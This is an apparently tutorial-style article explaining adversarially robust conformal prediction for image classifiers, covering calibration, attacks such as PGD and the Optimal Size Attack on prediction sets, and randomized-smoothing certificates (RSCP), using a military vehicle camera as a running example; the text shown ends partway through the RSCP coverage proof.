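# Adversarially robust conformal prediction by randomized smoothing, and what it costs on embedded hardware

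## What does conformal prediction promise, and what would it mean for the promise to survive an attack?

Conformal prediction turns the output of a predictive model into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. An ordinary image classifier returns a single label, such as "truck", while a conformal method returns a prediction set, such as {truck, bus}. The user chooses beforehand the probability, say 90%, that the set contains the true label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the first forms of the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the late 1990s. The guarantee requires no assumption about the model, so it holds even for a poor classifier. But it requires an assumption about the data, and a small deliberate change to a single image is enough to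 violate that assumption. Adversarially robust conformal prediction aims to keep the guarantee under such changes.

The running example is a camera on a military vehicle, with a small onboard computer that runs a classifier with ten classes: car, truck, bus, tractor, tank, motorcycle, bicycle, person, animal and empty road. The images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, the format of CIFAR-10, a research benchmark that also has ten classes. The system shows an operator the prediction set for each image unless the set has more than three labels. In that case the system abstains, and the operator has to identify the object without its help.

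### Scores, threshold, set

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which starts from a trained classifier and never retrains it. The engineer first chooses a conformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how well label y agrees with image x, such as the classifier's probability for y. The engineer then takes a calibration set of n labelled images that were not used in training, computes the score of each image's true label, sorts the n scores, and picks a threshold q near the low end. When a new image arrives, the computer scores all ten labels and puts every label whose score is at least q into the prediction set. Ordinary, or vanilla, conformal prediction needs one forward pass (one run of the model) per image, the same as plain classification, plus ten comparisons.

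The split version is named for its separation of training data from calibration data. A classifier tends to be more confident about images it trained on, so calibrating on those images would set the threshold too high, and the sets would miss the true label too often.

With n = 99 calibration images and an error rate α of 0.1, for a target of 90%, the threshold is the 10th smallest calibration score. Suppose it is 0.10. For a new image, the classifier gives truck 0.55, bus 0.25, tractor 0.12 and car 0.05, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other six classes. The prediction set is {truck, bus, tractor}.

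The 90% follows from ranks alone. The new image's true label is still unknown, but its score and the 99 calibration scores make 100 numbers. If the new image came from the same source as the calibration images, nothing distinguishes its score from the others, so (leaving ties aside) it is equally likely to hold each of the 100 places in the ranking. The set misses the true label exactly when that score is below the 10th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the places 1 to 10. The probability of this is 10/100. The argument doesn't depend on what the scores measure or how good the classifier is.

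For other values of n, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if no scores tie, it is exactly (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, then divided by n + 1. With 100 calibration images, coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. With fewer than nine, k is zero, so no calibration score is low enough to guarantee the coverage, and the method must return the trivial set of all ten labels.

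The rank argument assumes that the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. The assumption can fail for the vehicle even without an attacker, because calibration images from a summer exercise and test images from a winter road are not exchangeable.

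Although any score gives valid coverage, the choice matters a good deal for the sets. The bare class probability goes by the name TPS, for threshold prediction sets (some papers call it HPS). Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that it produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. The usual remedy is APS, adaptive prediction sets, which looks at cumulative probability. In the conformity form that Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, use, the score is

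s(x, y) = −(ρ(x, y) + u · π(x, y)),

where π(x, y) is the classifier's probability for y, ρ(x, y) is the total probability of all labels it ranks above y, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. For tractor in the example ρ is 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80, so its score falls somewhere between −0.80 and −0.92 depending on u. If calibration with APS gave a threshold of −0.85, tractor would enter the set only when u came out below about 0.42. The same image can thus give different sets on two runs, which is harmless on clean data and becomes awkward once an attacker enters.

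Many papers, and the two textbooks by Angelopoulos and his co-authors, use the opposite but equivalent sign convention, in which scores are high when label and input disagree. The threshold is then near the top of the list, and the set contains the labels whose scores are at or below it.

### What 90% leaves open

Coverage is an average over both test images and calibration sets, but each vehicle has only one calibration set, which fixes its long-run coverage at some value near 90%. If the images are independent draws and the scores have no ties, that value follows a Beta distribution. For n = 99 calibration images, the distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a vehicle with an unlucky calibration set could have 85% coverage for its whole service life. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically puts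 coverage between 88% and 92%.

Average coverage also doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular class. Suppose tanks make up 10% of the images, the set for a tank never contains "tank", and every other set is right. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the system is useless for finding tanks. An engineer can fix this by calibrating a separate threshold for each class, if there are enough calibration images of each. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when inputs vary continuously, no method can usefully guarantee coverage for every individual image without further assumptions.

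The coverage guarantee also doesn't limit set size. If the scores were pure noise, each label would enter the set with a probability of about 90%, so the operator would see nine labels out of ten on average, and coverage would still be valid. Abstaining on large sets can leave the operator with coverage below 90%. If half the images give large sets that contain the truth 98% of the time, and half give single labels that are right 82% of the time, overall coverage is 90%. But the system abstains on the large sets, so the operator acts only on the single labels. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately by set size for this sort of reason.

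### Which changes the attacker may make

No method can keep its coverage against arbitrary changes and still be informative, because an attacker who may replace the whole image can substitute a photograph of something else. Robust methods therefore fix a threat model, the set of changes that the attacker may make. The allowed images usually form a ball of radius r around the clean image x, which contains every altered image x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r.

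Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. An image in the running example consists of 3,072 values, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The ℓ2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. With an ℓ2 budget of r = 0.5, the attacker can move one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each, which is a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an ℓ∞ budget of eight steps, the attacker can shift every value by up to eight steps.

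The two balls overlap, but neither contains the other. Shifting all values by eight steps is an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. The half-range change to one value lies inside that ball but far outside the ℓ∞ one. Image size also matters, because an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about a third of one brightness step.

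Researchers usually assume the strongest attacker they can imagine within the ball. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), which studies certificates for single-label classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, the parameters and the clean image, and lacks only the random noise that the defender draws afresh for each query. The attack takes place at test time (evasion) and leaves the calibration set clean. An attacker who tampers with the calibration set (poisoning) moves the threshold itself, which needs a different defence.

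### Coverage for every permitted change

An attack breaks exchangeability because it alters only the test image. The attacker chooses the change to lower the true label's score while the 99 calibration scores stay where they were, so the true label's score is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 places in the ranking. Suppose that, in the example, a permitted change can lower a score by at most 0.3. The true label is then guaranteed to stay in the set only if its clean score was at least 0.40. If 0.40 is the 36th smallest calibration score, the clean score reaches it with probability 64%, so the vanilla set can guarantee only 64% coverage under attack. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) proves the general form of this bound and reports that actual coverage on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to about 30% under attack.

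One could try to restore exchangeability by attacking the calibration images too. That works if the defender knows exactly which procedure the attacker will use, and lasts until the attacker changes it. Robust coverage is a condition that does not depend on the procedure. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, state it in essentially this form:

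Pr[ y ∈ C_r(x̃) for every x̃ in B_r(x) ] ≥ 1 − α.

Here x is the clean test image, y its true label, B_r(x) the ball of radius r around x, and C_r the robust prediction set. With probability at least 90% over the draw of the calibration set and the clean test image, no change within the ball removes the true label from the set. Because "for every" is inside the probability, an image counts as a success only if its set still contains the true label under the worst change for that image. The guarantee holds whichever attack algorithm produced x̃, and also when there was no attack. A method's certified radius is the largest r for which it can prove this guarantee.

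The condition needs rewording for APS because whether y is in the set for x̃ depends on a random draw. An attacker can do damage by making inclusion less likely without making it impossible. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) point out this vagueness in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, and use the probability that y is in the set instead of treating inclusion as a yes-or-no event. They require that the true label's lowest probability of inclusion under attack, averaged over clean images and calibration sets, be at least 1 − α.

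Either way, the guarantee still requires exchangeability, now between the calibration images and the clean image behind the altered one, and it remains an average over such clean images. This is a problem in a military setting, where the opponent may also control what stands in front of the camera. If the opponent sends only tanks down the road, the clean images no longer resemble the calibration set, and robust coverage gives no protection even though no pixel has been altered.

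The defender receives only x̃, while the rank argument holds only for x. So for each label the useful question is whether some clean image from which the attacker could have started would have put that label into the vanilla set. The robust set contains every label for which the answer is yes:

C_r(x̃) = { y : the maximum of s(x′, y) over all possible clean images x′ is at least q }.

The vanilla set for the clean image x contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Since x is itself one of the candidates x′, the robust set for x̃ includes every label in the vanilla set for x, so it also contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

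The candidates form what Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call the inverted ball, the smallest set around x̃ that is sure to contain the clean image. For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, this is the attacker's ball re-centred on x̃, because distance is symmetric. It differs for other threat models, so if the attacker can only darken pixels, for example, the defender has to search among brighter images.

The defender can also search in advance for the lowest score each clean calibration image could get within the ball, and set the threshold from those lowered scores. The altered test image then needs no search, because its true-label score is at least the worst-case score for its clean original, which is exchangeable with the lowered calibration scores.

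Both versions make the same allowance for every label, including the wrong ones, so the sets grow. Suppose the image with scores of 0.55 for truck and 0.05 for car might have been altered. If no permitted change could move a score by more than 0.06, the defender would have to accept every label with an observed score of at least 0.04. Car would join the set, bringing it to four labels, and the system would abstain. If a change could move a score by 0.3, the cut-off would fall below zero and the set would include all ten labels. A useful robust set therefore needs scores that barely change within the ball and a proof of this. A neural network's raw probabilities provide neither, and finding the exact maximum over the ball is intractable for a large network. A method can instead compute a certificate, which is a proved bound on how much the scores can change. The most widely applicable way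 to get one is to average the scores over randomly noised copies of the image.

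## How can an attacker shrink or inflate a prediction set?

A certificate has to hold for the worst change within the ball, and which change is worst depends on the attacker's goal. The truck in the running example has scores of 0.55 for truck, 0.25 for bus, 0.12 for tractor and 0.05 for car, with a threshold of 0.10. An attacker could push "truck" out of the set, so that the operator chooses among wrong labels. The attacker could go further and cut the set down to {bus}, which looks to the operator like the most certain answer the system can give. Or the attacker could keep "truck" and add labels until there are more than three and the system abstains. Robust coverage limits how often an attacker can remove the true label, and therefore how often a single wrong label can replace it, but it doesn't limit how many labels an attacker can add.

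### Pushing the true label out

To remove the true label y, the attacker looks for the altered image x̃ in the ball that minimises s(x̃, y). When the score is the class probability, attacks on ordinary classifiers already do this, because they maximise the classifier's loss, −log π(x̃, y), which rises as the true label's probability falls. Attack software written for single-label classifiers therefore works against conformal prediction unchanged. The only difference is when the attack succeeds. A plain classifier is fooled once "bus" overtakes "truck", say at 0.45 against 0.35, but "truck" stays in the prediction set until its score falls below 0.10.

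The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss responds to a small change in each of the image's 3,072 values and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads out of the ball, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It typically repeats this process 10 to 100 times. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes the ℓ∞ version, in which each step shifts every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step. PGD may miss the worst change in the ball, so coverage measured under PGD is an upper bound on the worst-case coverage.

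PGD requires the model's parameters, to compute gradients, and the true label, which an attacker driving the truck would know. It doesn't require the threshold, because pushing the score as low as possible is the best attack against any threshold. An attacker who can query the model can do without the parameters by using SPSA, another attack that Luo and colleagues test, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on pairs of slightly shifted images.

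Like Gendler and colleagues, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski find that vanilla coverage falls drastically under changes too small to notice. They also find that coverage falls more slowly when the scores come from noised copies of the image, even if the defender computes no certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues see the same pattern with a CIFAR-10 classifier and a noise level of 0.5. They calibrated on clean images and attacked only the test images, which matches the vehicle's situation because its threshold is fixed before any attack.

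### An attack that allows for the noise

Testing smoothed scores with ordinary PGD would flatter them. PGD fits its change to one exact image, while the defender runs the model on noised copies. At a noise level of 0.5, the noise on a 32 by 32 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than fifty times an attack budget of 0.5, and a dip in the score that PGD found at one point can easily disappear under it. The attacker should instead minimise the average,

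E[ s(x̃ + ε, y) ],

where ε is the random noise. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws several noisy copies, computes the gradient on each and steps along the mean. Zargarbashi and colleagues use an attack of this kind, PGDSmooth, which they take from a 2019 paper by Hadi Salman and colleagues, and report that it is stronger than plain PGD against smoothed scores. The slower fall in coverage is therefore not just the result of a badly aimed attack. The attacker pays for the better aim in computation: with 50 copies and 20 steps, the attack takes 1,000 gradient computations per image instead of 20.

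The attacker needs the averaging only because they can't know the noise in advance. If the defender drew the noise once and reused it, an attacker who learned it could treat the model and noise as one ordinary function and run plain PGD on it. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the guarantee of their single-sample method holds on average over the noise, and that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed. The defence on the vehicle therefore depends partly on its random number generator.

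### Leaving one wrong label

To produce the set {bus}, the attacker has to raise the score for bus until every other label falls below the threshold, because lowering the score for truck isn't enough. The targeted form of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Luo and colleagues describe, looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the logit of a chosen label (the model's raw output before conversion to a probability) exceed every other logit by a margin κ. With a threshold of 0.10 on class probabilities, a margin of 2.3 is enough, since each other label then has at most a tenth of bus's probability and so less than 0.10. Knowing the threshold helps the attacker choose the margin, but an attacker who doesn't know it can use a larger one. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label, only that it isn't "bus".

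In the running example, the set can't be empty because the largest of ten probabilities is always at least 0.10. Every successful removal of "truck" therefore leaves at least one wrong label. Both {bus} and {bus, tractor, car} count as misses in coverage figures, but only the larger set gives an operator some reason to look again. Luo and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on medical images, but they measured coverage and average set size, which don't show how often a single wrong label remained.

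### Why the same attack can look like lost coverage or like large sets

Suppose PGD lowers the score of the true label, "truck", to 0.02. With a threshold of 0.10 from clean calibration images, the set excludes "truck", and the experimenter records a loss of coverage. If the defender had run the same attack on the calibration images, their true-label scores would have dropped too, and the 10th smallest, which sets the threshold, might be 0.004. The set would then include "truck" and every other label that scores at least 0.004, quite possibly all ten labels. The experimenter would record 90% coverage and very large sets. Interpreting a set size measured under attack therefore requires knowing whether the threshold came from clean or attacked images.

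Clean calibration can prevent an attacker from inflating the set enough to make the system abstain. Class probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/q labels can reach a threshold of q. If the classifier were accurate enough for a clean threshold of 0.30, the vanilla set would contain at most three labels under any attack on the image, too few for the system to abstain. The three-label limit no longer holds once the defender recalibrates on attacked images and the threshold drops. The 1/q bound also doesn't apply to APS, whose scores are cumulative.

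Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ordinarily trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three conformal methods: APS, RAPS (a variant that penalises long lists of labels) and RSCP, the first method to use smoothed scores. For APS and RAPS they ran 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of eight brightness steps. For RSCP they ran 20 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, four times the 0.125 used in earlier papers on conformal prediction. Coverage stayed good for all three methods, but the sets grew to include nearly all 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, they averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels respectively.

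The good coverage and nearly trivial sets suggest that Liu and colleagues computed their thresholds on attacked images. They attribute the large sets to a classifier that the attack has completely broken, but with a threshold computed on clean images, such a classifier should have lost coverage, as it did in the experiments above. If the thresholds did come from attacked images, the result shows how little information the model's outputs still carry under attack. It doesn't show that an attacker could make a vehicle with a fixed threshold display ten labels.

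Luo and colleagues explicitly state that they attacked both calibration and test images, and their results follow the same pattern. For abdominal CT scans in eleven classes, an undefended model with APS averaged 1.27 labels on clean images and 8.90 under PGD, with coverage of about 90% in both cases. Under the gradient-free SPSA attack, it averaged 7.69. They also grouped the sets by size and found that, under PGD, coverage in the worst group was 53 percentage points away from the 90% target. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, it must have been about 37% in that group. They don't identify the group, but if it consists of small sets, an operator who acts only on small sets would be wrong most of the time while average coverage stayed on target.

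### The Optimal Size Attack

An attack that sharply lowers accuracy may not be the one that enlarges prediction sets most, because higher accuracy does not always come with smaller sets. Liu and colleagues compared models trained on attacked images (adversarial training) and found that a refinement called MART raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 47.8% to 48.7%, while the average set grew from 2.54 to 3.07 labels. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) therefore designed an attack on set size, the Optimal Size Attack (OPSA).

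The difficulty is that the number of labels in a set only changes when a score crosses the threshold. Everywhere else it is flat, so it has no useful gradient. Bao and colleagues replace it with a soft set size,

M(x, τ) = Σₖ g( (fₖ(x) − τ) / T ), with g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where fₖ(x) is the logit of label k and τ is the threshold. The function g rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a label far above the threshold counts as nearly 1, one far below as nearly 0, and one exactly at the threshold as a half. The temperature T controls how abrupt the rise is, and as T shrinks towards zero the sum approaches the ordinary count.

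An attacker usually doesn't know τ. OPSA puts the true label's own logit in its place and maximises

Σₖ g( (fₖ(x̃) − f_y(x̃)) / T )

over the images x̃ in the ball. The reason is that a set containing the true label must also contain every label with a higher score, whatever the threshold is. The sum is thus a soft count of the labels that come into the set along with the true one. The attacker needs the model's gradients and the true label, but neither the threshold nor α. The search works much like PGD, with a random starting point, repeated steps up the gradient, and a projection back into the ball and the valid brightness range.

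The truck image shows the effect of maximizing this objective. Bao and colleagues use T = 1, for which each term simplifies to π(k)/(π(k) + π(y)), where π is the class probability. On the clean image the sum is 1.13. Suppose the attack changes the scores to 0.30 for bus, 0.28 for tractor, 0.20 for car and 0.12 for truck, with the remaining 0.10 spread evenly over the other six classes. The sum rises to 3.27, the set at a threshold of 0.10 has four labels, and the system abstains. If the attack continues until truck is at 0.08 and the other six classes share 0.14, the sum rises to 4.14, but "truck" drops out of the set and the operator sees {bus, tractor, car}. This can happen because OPSA targets the true label's rank, so against a fixed clean threshold it can go from enlarging the set to removing the true label.

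Bao and colleagues didn't have this problem in their experiments, because they too attacked both the calibration and the test images, and coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of eight brightness steps. The attacks they compared with OPSA included FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, a gradient-free attack called Square with 1,000 queries per image, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing classifiers. The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10, out of ten labels, for models that differ in their adversarial training. TRADES, MART and BETA are published variants of this training, and the last row is a model trained against OPSA.

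| Training | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | OPSA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.07 | 5.77 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 |
| BETA | 7.06 | 6.84 | 7.71 | 7.34 |
| OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.36 | 3.11 |

OPSA produces the largest sets in the first four rows, but they are only 0.03 to 0.22 labels larger than PGD's. The results are similar on CIFAR-100, where the FGSM-trained model's sets average 65.56 labels out of 100 under OPSA and 64.95 under PGD. An attacker who wants large sets therefore gains little from a special objective. This makes sense because lowering the true label's probability usually lowers its rank too. The two CIFAR tables leave out models with ordinary training, so they don't show whether the same holds for those models.

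The gap between OPSA and AutoAttack is wider, and it matters more to a defender because AutoAttack is a common benchmark for robust classifiers. On the TRADES model, AutoAttack inflates the sets to 2.66 labels and OPSA to 4.02, probably because AutoAttack stops once the top label is wrong and doesn't push the true label further down. An engineer who tested the vehicle's system with AutoAttack alone would underestimate how large the sets can get. Access to the model also makes a difference. Square, which uses no gradients, inflates the same model's sets to only 2.16 labels, compared with 1.51 with no attack.

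### Set size as the stake in a game

So far the defender's model has been fixed and the attacker has moved second. Luo and colleagues let both sides choose, in a zero-sum game where the attacker's gain is the average set size and the defender's loss is the same number. The defender picks a model f and the attacker picks an attack g, and the defender wants to achieve

min over f of max over g of E|C(g(x))|.

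The attacker can use FGSM, PGD, SPSA or Carlini–Wagner, or leave the images alone. The defender has six models. One is trained ordinarily, three are trained adversarially against FGSM, PGD and SPSA respectively, and two combine the others by taking the highest or the lowest output for each label. For each model, the defender calibrates once under each of the attacker's five options and keeps the most cautious threshold, so that coverage should hold whichever option the attacker picks. The average set sizes on separate images then fill a table with a row for each model and a column for each option. The solution of the game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own.

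Their results for PathMNIST, a dataset of colon tissue images in nine classes, give a simple equilibrium when the score is APS. The model trained against SPSA produces its largest prediction sets under FGSM, with an average of 2.85 labels, and every other model has a higher worst-case average. If the attacker chooses FGSM, no other model averages fewer than 2.85 labels. The defender should therefore always use the SPSA model. Luo and colleagues report that the best defence is often a single model, although the theory allows for random mixtures.

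An attacker can inflate prediction sets without altering any image, by making the defender prepare for strong attacks. In the game, with the ordinary model and APS, clean PathMNIST images get an average of 2.19 labels when the threshold comes from clean images, and 8.05 of the nine possible labels when it has to cover all five options.

Like any calibration on attacked images, this protects only against the listed attacks, and OPSA isn't one of them. Even under PGD, which was one of the options in calibration, coverage on PathMNIST was only 56% with RSCP scores and the ordinary model. If the attacked calibration and test scores had been exchangeable, coverage would have been about 90% or higher, so they can't have been. Apparently it is hard to reproduce an attacker's procedure faithfully, even when the same people write both the attack and the defense.

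### From inflation to forced abstention

Average set size is also the wrong payoff for the vehicle. Its system abstains when a set has four or more labels, so an attacker benefits from raising a set from three labels to four but not from enlarging it further. The truck image has three labels in its set, and car has a score of 0.05. If the attacker can move 0.05 of probability from truck to car, the scores become 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.10, and the system abstains. An average of 2.85 labels could mean that nearly every set has three labels, or that a quarter of them have eight and the rest have about one. The relevant payoff is the share of images whose sets have more than three labels, which the game could use instead of the average.

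A coverage guarantee can't prevent an attacker from inflating prediction sets, since adding labels to a set never removes the true one. If an attacker inflates the set for every tank and leaves all other images alone, the system abstains on every tank. Measured coverage stays the same or rises, because each inflated set contains "tank".

How much harm this does depends on what happens after the system abstains. A person can usually still recognise a truck whose pixel values have shifted by a few brightness steps, so the direct harm is the loss of the operator's time. If the system normally abstains on 5% of 1,000 images, the operator has 50 to identify. An attacker who inflates the sets for 200 of the images raises that to about 240. An inflated set is still better than {bus}, because the operator knows that the system has no answer. But fog or an unfamiliar road can also cause a burst of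 abstentions, so a burst is poor evidence of an attack.

Protection against removal can make inflation easier. Suppose an image scores 0.80 for truck, 0.12 for bus, 0.05 for tractor and 0.02 for car, and again that no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.06. Against the vanilla threshold of 0.10, the attacker would have to raise both tractor and car to 0.10, but car can't get past 0.08, so the attacker can't make the system abstain. The robust version accepts every label that scores at least 0.04. Its set already contains tractor, so the attacker only has to raise car by 0.02 to make it abstain. A bound on how far scores can move also limits how many labels an attacker can add, but the defender has to prove that limit separately from coverage.

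## How does adding random noise to the input produce a guarantee?

The limit of 0.06 on how far a score can move was an assumption, and an ordinary neural network comes with no such limit. Randomized smoothing creates one by changing the score. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's 3,072 values, runs the classifier on the noisy copy, and averages a label's score over all the noise that could have come up:

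ŝ(x, y) = E[ s(x + ε, y) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

This average is the smoothed score. The guarantee assumes that the defender knows it exactly, but a computer can only estimate it from a limited number of forward passes.

### Overlapping clouds

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. When an attacker moves x to x̃, the cloud moves with it. We can measure how much the old and new clouds overlap by rotating the coordinate axes so that one lies along the attacker's change. The clouds are identical along the other 3,071 axes. Along that one axis, they are two bell curves. With σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of r = 0.25, the curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 and centres 0.25 apart, so they share about 80% of their area.

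One can therefore pair noisy copies of x and x̃ so that in 80% of the pairs both copies are the same image and get the same scores. If scores always lie between 0 and 1, they can differ by at most 1 in the other 20% of pairs. So an attacker with this budget can't move any smoothed score by more than 0.20, however erratic the classifier is. Smoothing makes the attack harder because the true label must score badly across a large part of the cloud around the attacked image, rather than at just one point in the ball.

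A flat allowance of 0.20 is too crude for the vehicle, though. Its threshold is 0.10, so the allowance would lower the cut-off below zero and put all ten labels into every set. A better bound has to depend on the smoothed score.

### The worst function with a given average

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind using differential privacy, a theory of data protection, and Bai Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible bound for classifiers that count one vote per noisy copy. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to averages of scores, which conformal prediction needs. *Position* (2025), a position paper on certified robustness, still rates this worst-case approach as the best-performing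 way to derive a smoothing certificate.

Suppose the defender knows only that the smoothed score at x is p. The classifier could then be any function h that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1 and averages p over the cloud around x. Among all these functions, one has the lowest average over the cloud around x̃. The classifier's smoothed score at x̃ can't be lower than that average.

To find this function, write μ(z) for the density of the first cloud at a noisy image z, and μ̃(z) for the density of the second. A high score at z raises the first average in proportion to μ(z) and the second in proportion to μ̃(z). The worst function has to reach p in the first cloud while adding as little as possible to the second, so it gives a score of 1 to the images where μ̃(z)/μ(z) is lowest and 0 to all the others. This is the logic of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical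 tests. For two Gaussian clouds with δ = x̃ − x, the ratio is

μ̃(z)/μ(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attacker's change, and it is lowest on the side away from x̃. The worst function therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change, with a score of 1 in the half-space behind it and 0 in front.

A short calculation, which Kumar and colleagues give in a slightly more general form, confirms that no other function does worse. Let S be the half-space and t the value of the ratio on its boundary. For any h that averages p over the first cloud, the second average exceeds that of the half-space by

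∫ outside S of h·μ̃ − ∫ inside S of (1 − h)·μ̃ ≥ t · [ ∫ outside S of h·μ − ∫ inside S of (1 − h)·μ ] = t · (p − p) = 0.

The inequality holds because μ̃ is at least tμ outside S and at most tμ inside it.

It remains to find the average of the half-space over the second cloud. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −1.28. The half-space contains a share p of the first cloud, which places its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, measured towards x̃. If the attacker uses the whole budget, x̃ lies r further along the same line, so the half-space contains only Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the second cloud. The mirror image of the argument gives the highest possible score, and together they form the Gaussian certificate:

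Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) ≤ ŝ(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

A smaller change moves the score less, so both bounds hold throughout the ball. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, no permitted change can move a smoothed score by more than r/σ, which is half a unit when σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25. If the smoothed score for truck is 0.55, it can fall to 0.35 or rise to 0.73. A score of 0.05 for car can rise only to 0.13. The largest possible move is the 0.20 from the overlap argument, which occurs when a score drops from 0.60 to 0.40.

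The same formula gives a certified radius for single-label classifiers. If the top label wins a share p of the votes at x, it keeps its majority as long as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) is above one half, which holds for every r below σΦ⁻¹(p). With 90% of the votes and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64.

### What the certificate leaves out

The formula includes neither the classifier's structure nor the number of pixels, which was the main attraction of smoothing in 2019. According to Cohen and colleagues, methods that analysed a network exactly had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), while smoothing worked on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. At a radius of 0.5, their best classifier was provably right on 49% of the ImageNet images, compared with 67% accuracy without an attack.

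This generality makes the bound pessimistic. If the defender knows only p, the bound can't be improved, because the half-space's score does fall that far. But the defender usually knows more. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores a label at 0.55 on every noisy copy. It must return 0.55 practically everywhere, since the cloud has some density at every point, so no attack can change the smoothed score. The certificate uses only the average of 0.55, so it has to allow for a half-space with a score of 1 on 55% of the cloud and 0 on the rest. At σ = 0.5, it guarantees a score above one half only up to a radius of 0.063. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues certified substantially more images by recording how the scores were distributed over the cloud as well as their average.

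The formula also doesn't show whether the classifier can recognise anything under the noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each value by half the full brightness range. Cohen and colleagues point out that such noisy images rarely resemble natural ones, so a classifier trained only on clean images has seen nothing like them. They therefore train it on noisy images with the same σ. The guarantee holds without this step, but the smoothed scores may then carry little information about the label.

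### RSCP: a lower threshold

Gendler and colleagues combined the certificate with split conformal prediction in a method called RSCP, for randomly smoothed conformal prediction. It requires a score between 0 and 1. The class probability already satisfies this, and adding 1 to the conformity form of APS brings it into the same range. In terms of conformity scores, the method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier, preferably on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
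2. For each of the n calibration images, which must be clean, compute the smoothed score of the true label and transform it to Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)).
3. Set q to the k-th smallest of the n transformed scores, with the same k as in vanilla conformal prediction.
4. Lower the threshold to q − r/σ.
5. For a new image, which may or may not be under attack, compute the transformed smoothed score of every label and return the labels that reach the lowered threshold.

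The noise does not upset exchangeability, because the defender treats every image in the same way.

The proof of robust coverage takes two lines. Let y be any label in the vanilla set for the clean image x, by which is meant the set with the smoothed scores and the original threshold q. Then, for every x̃ in the ball around x,

Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)) ≥ q, and so
Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x̃, y)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)) − r/σ ≥ q − r/σ.

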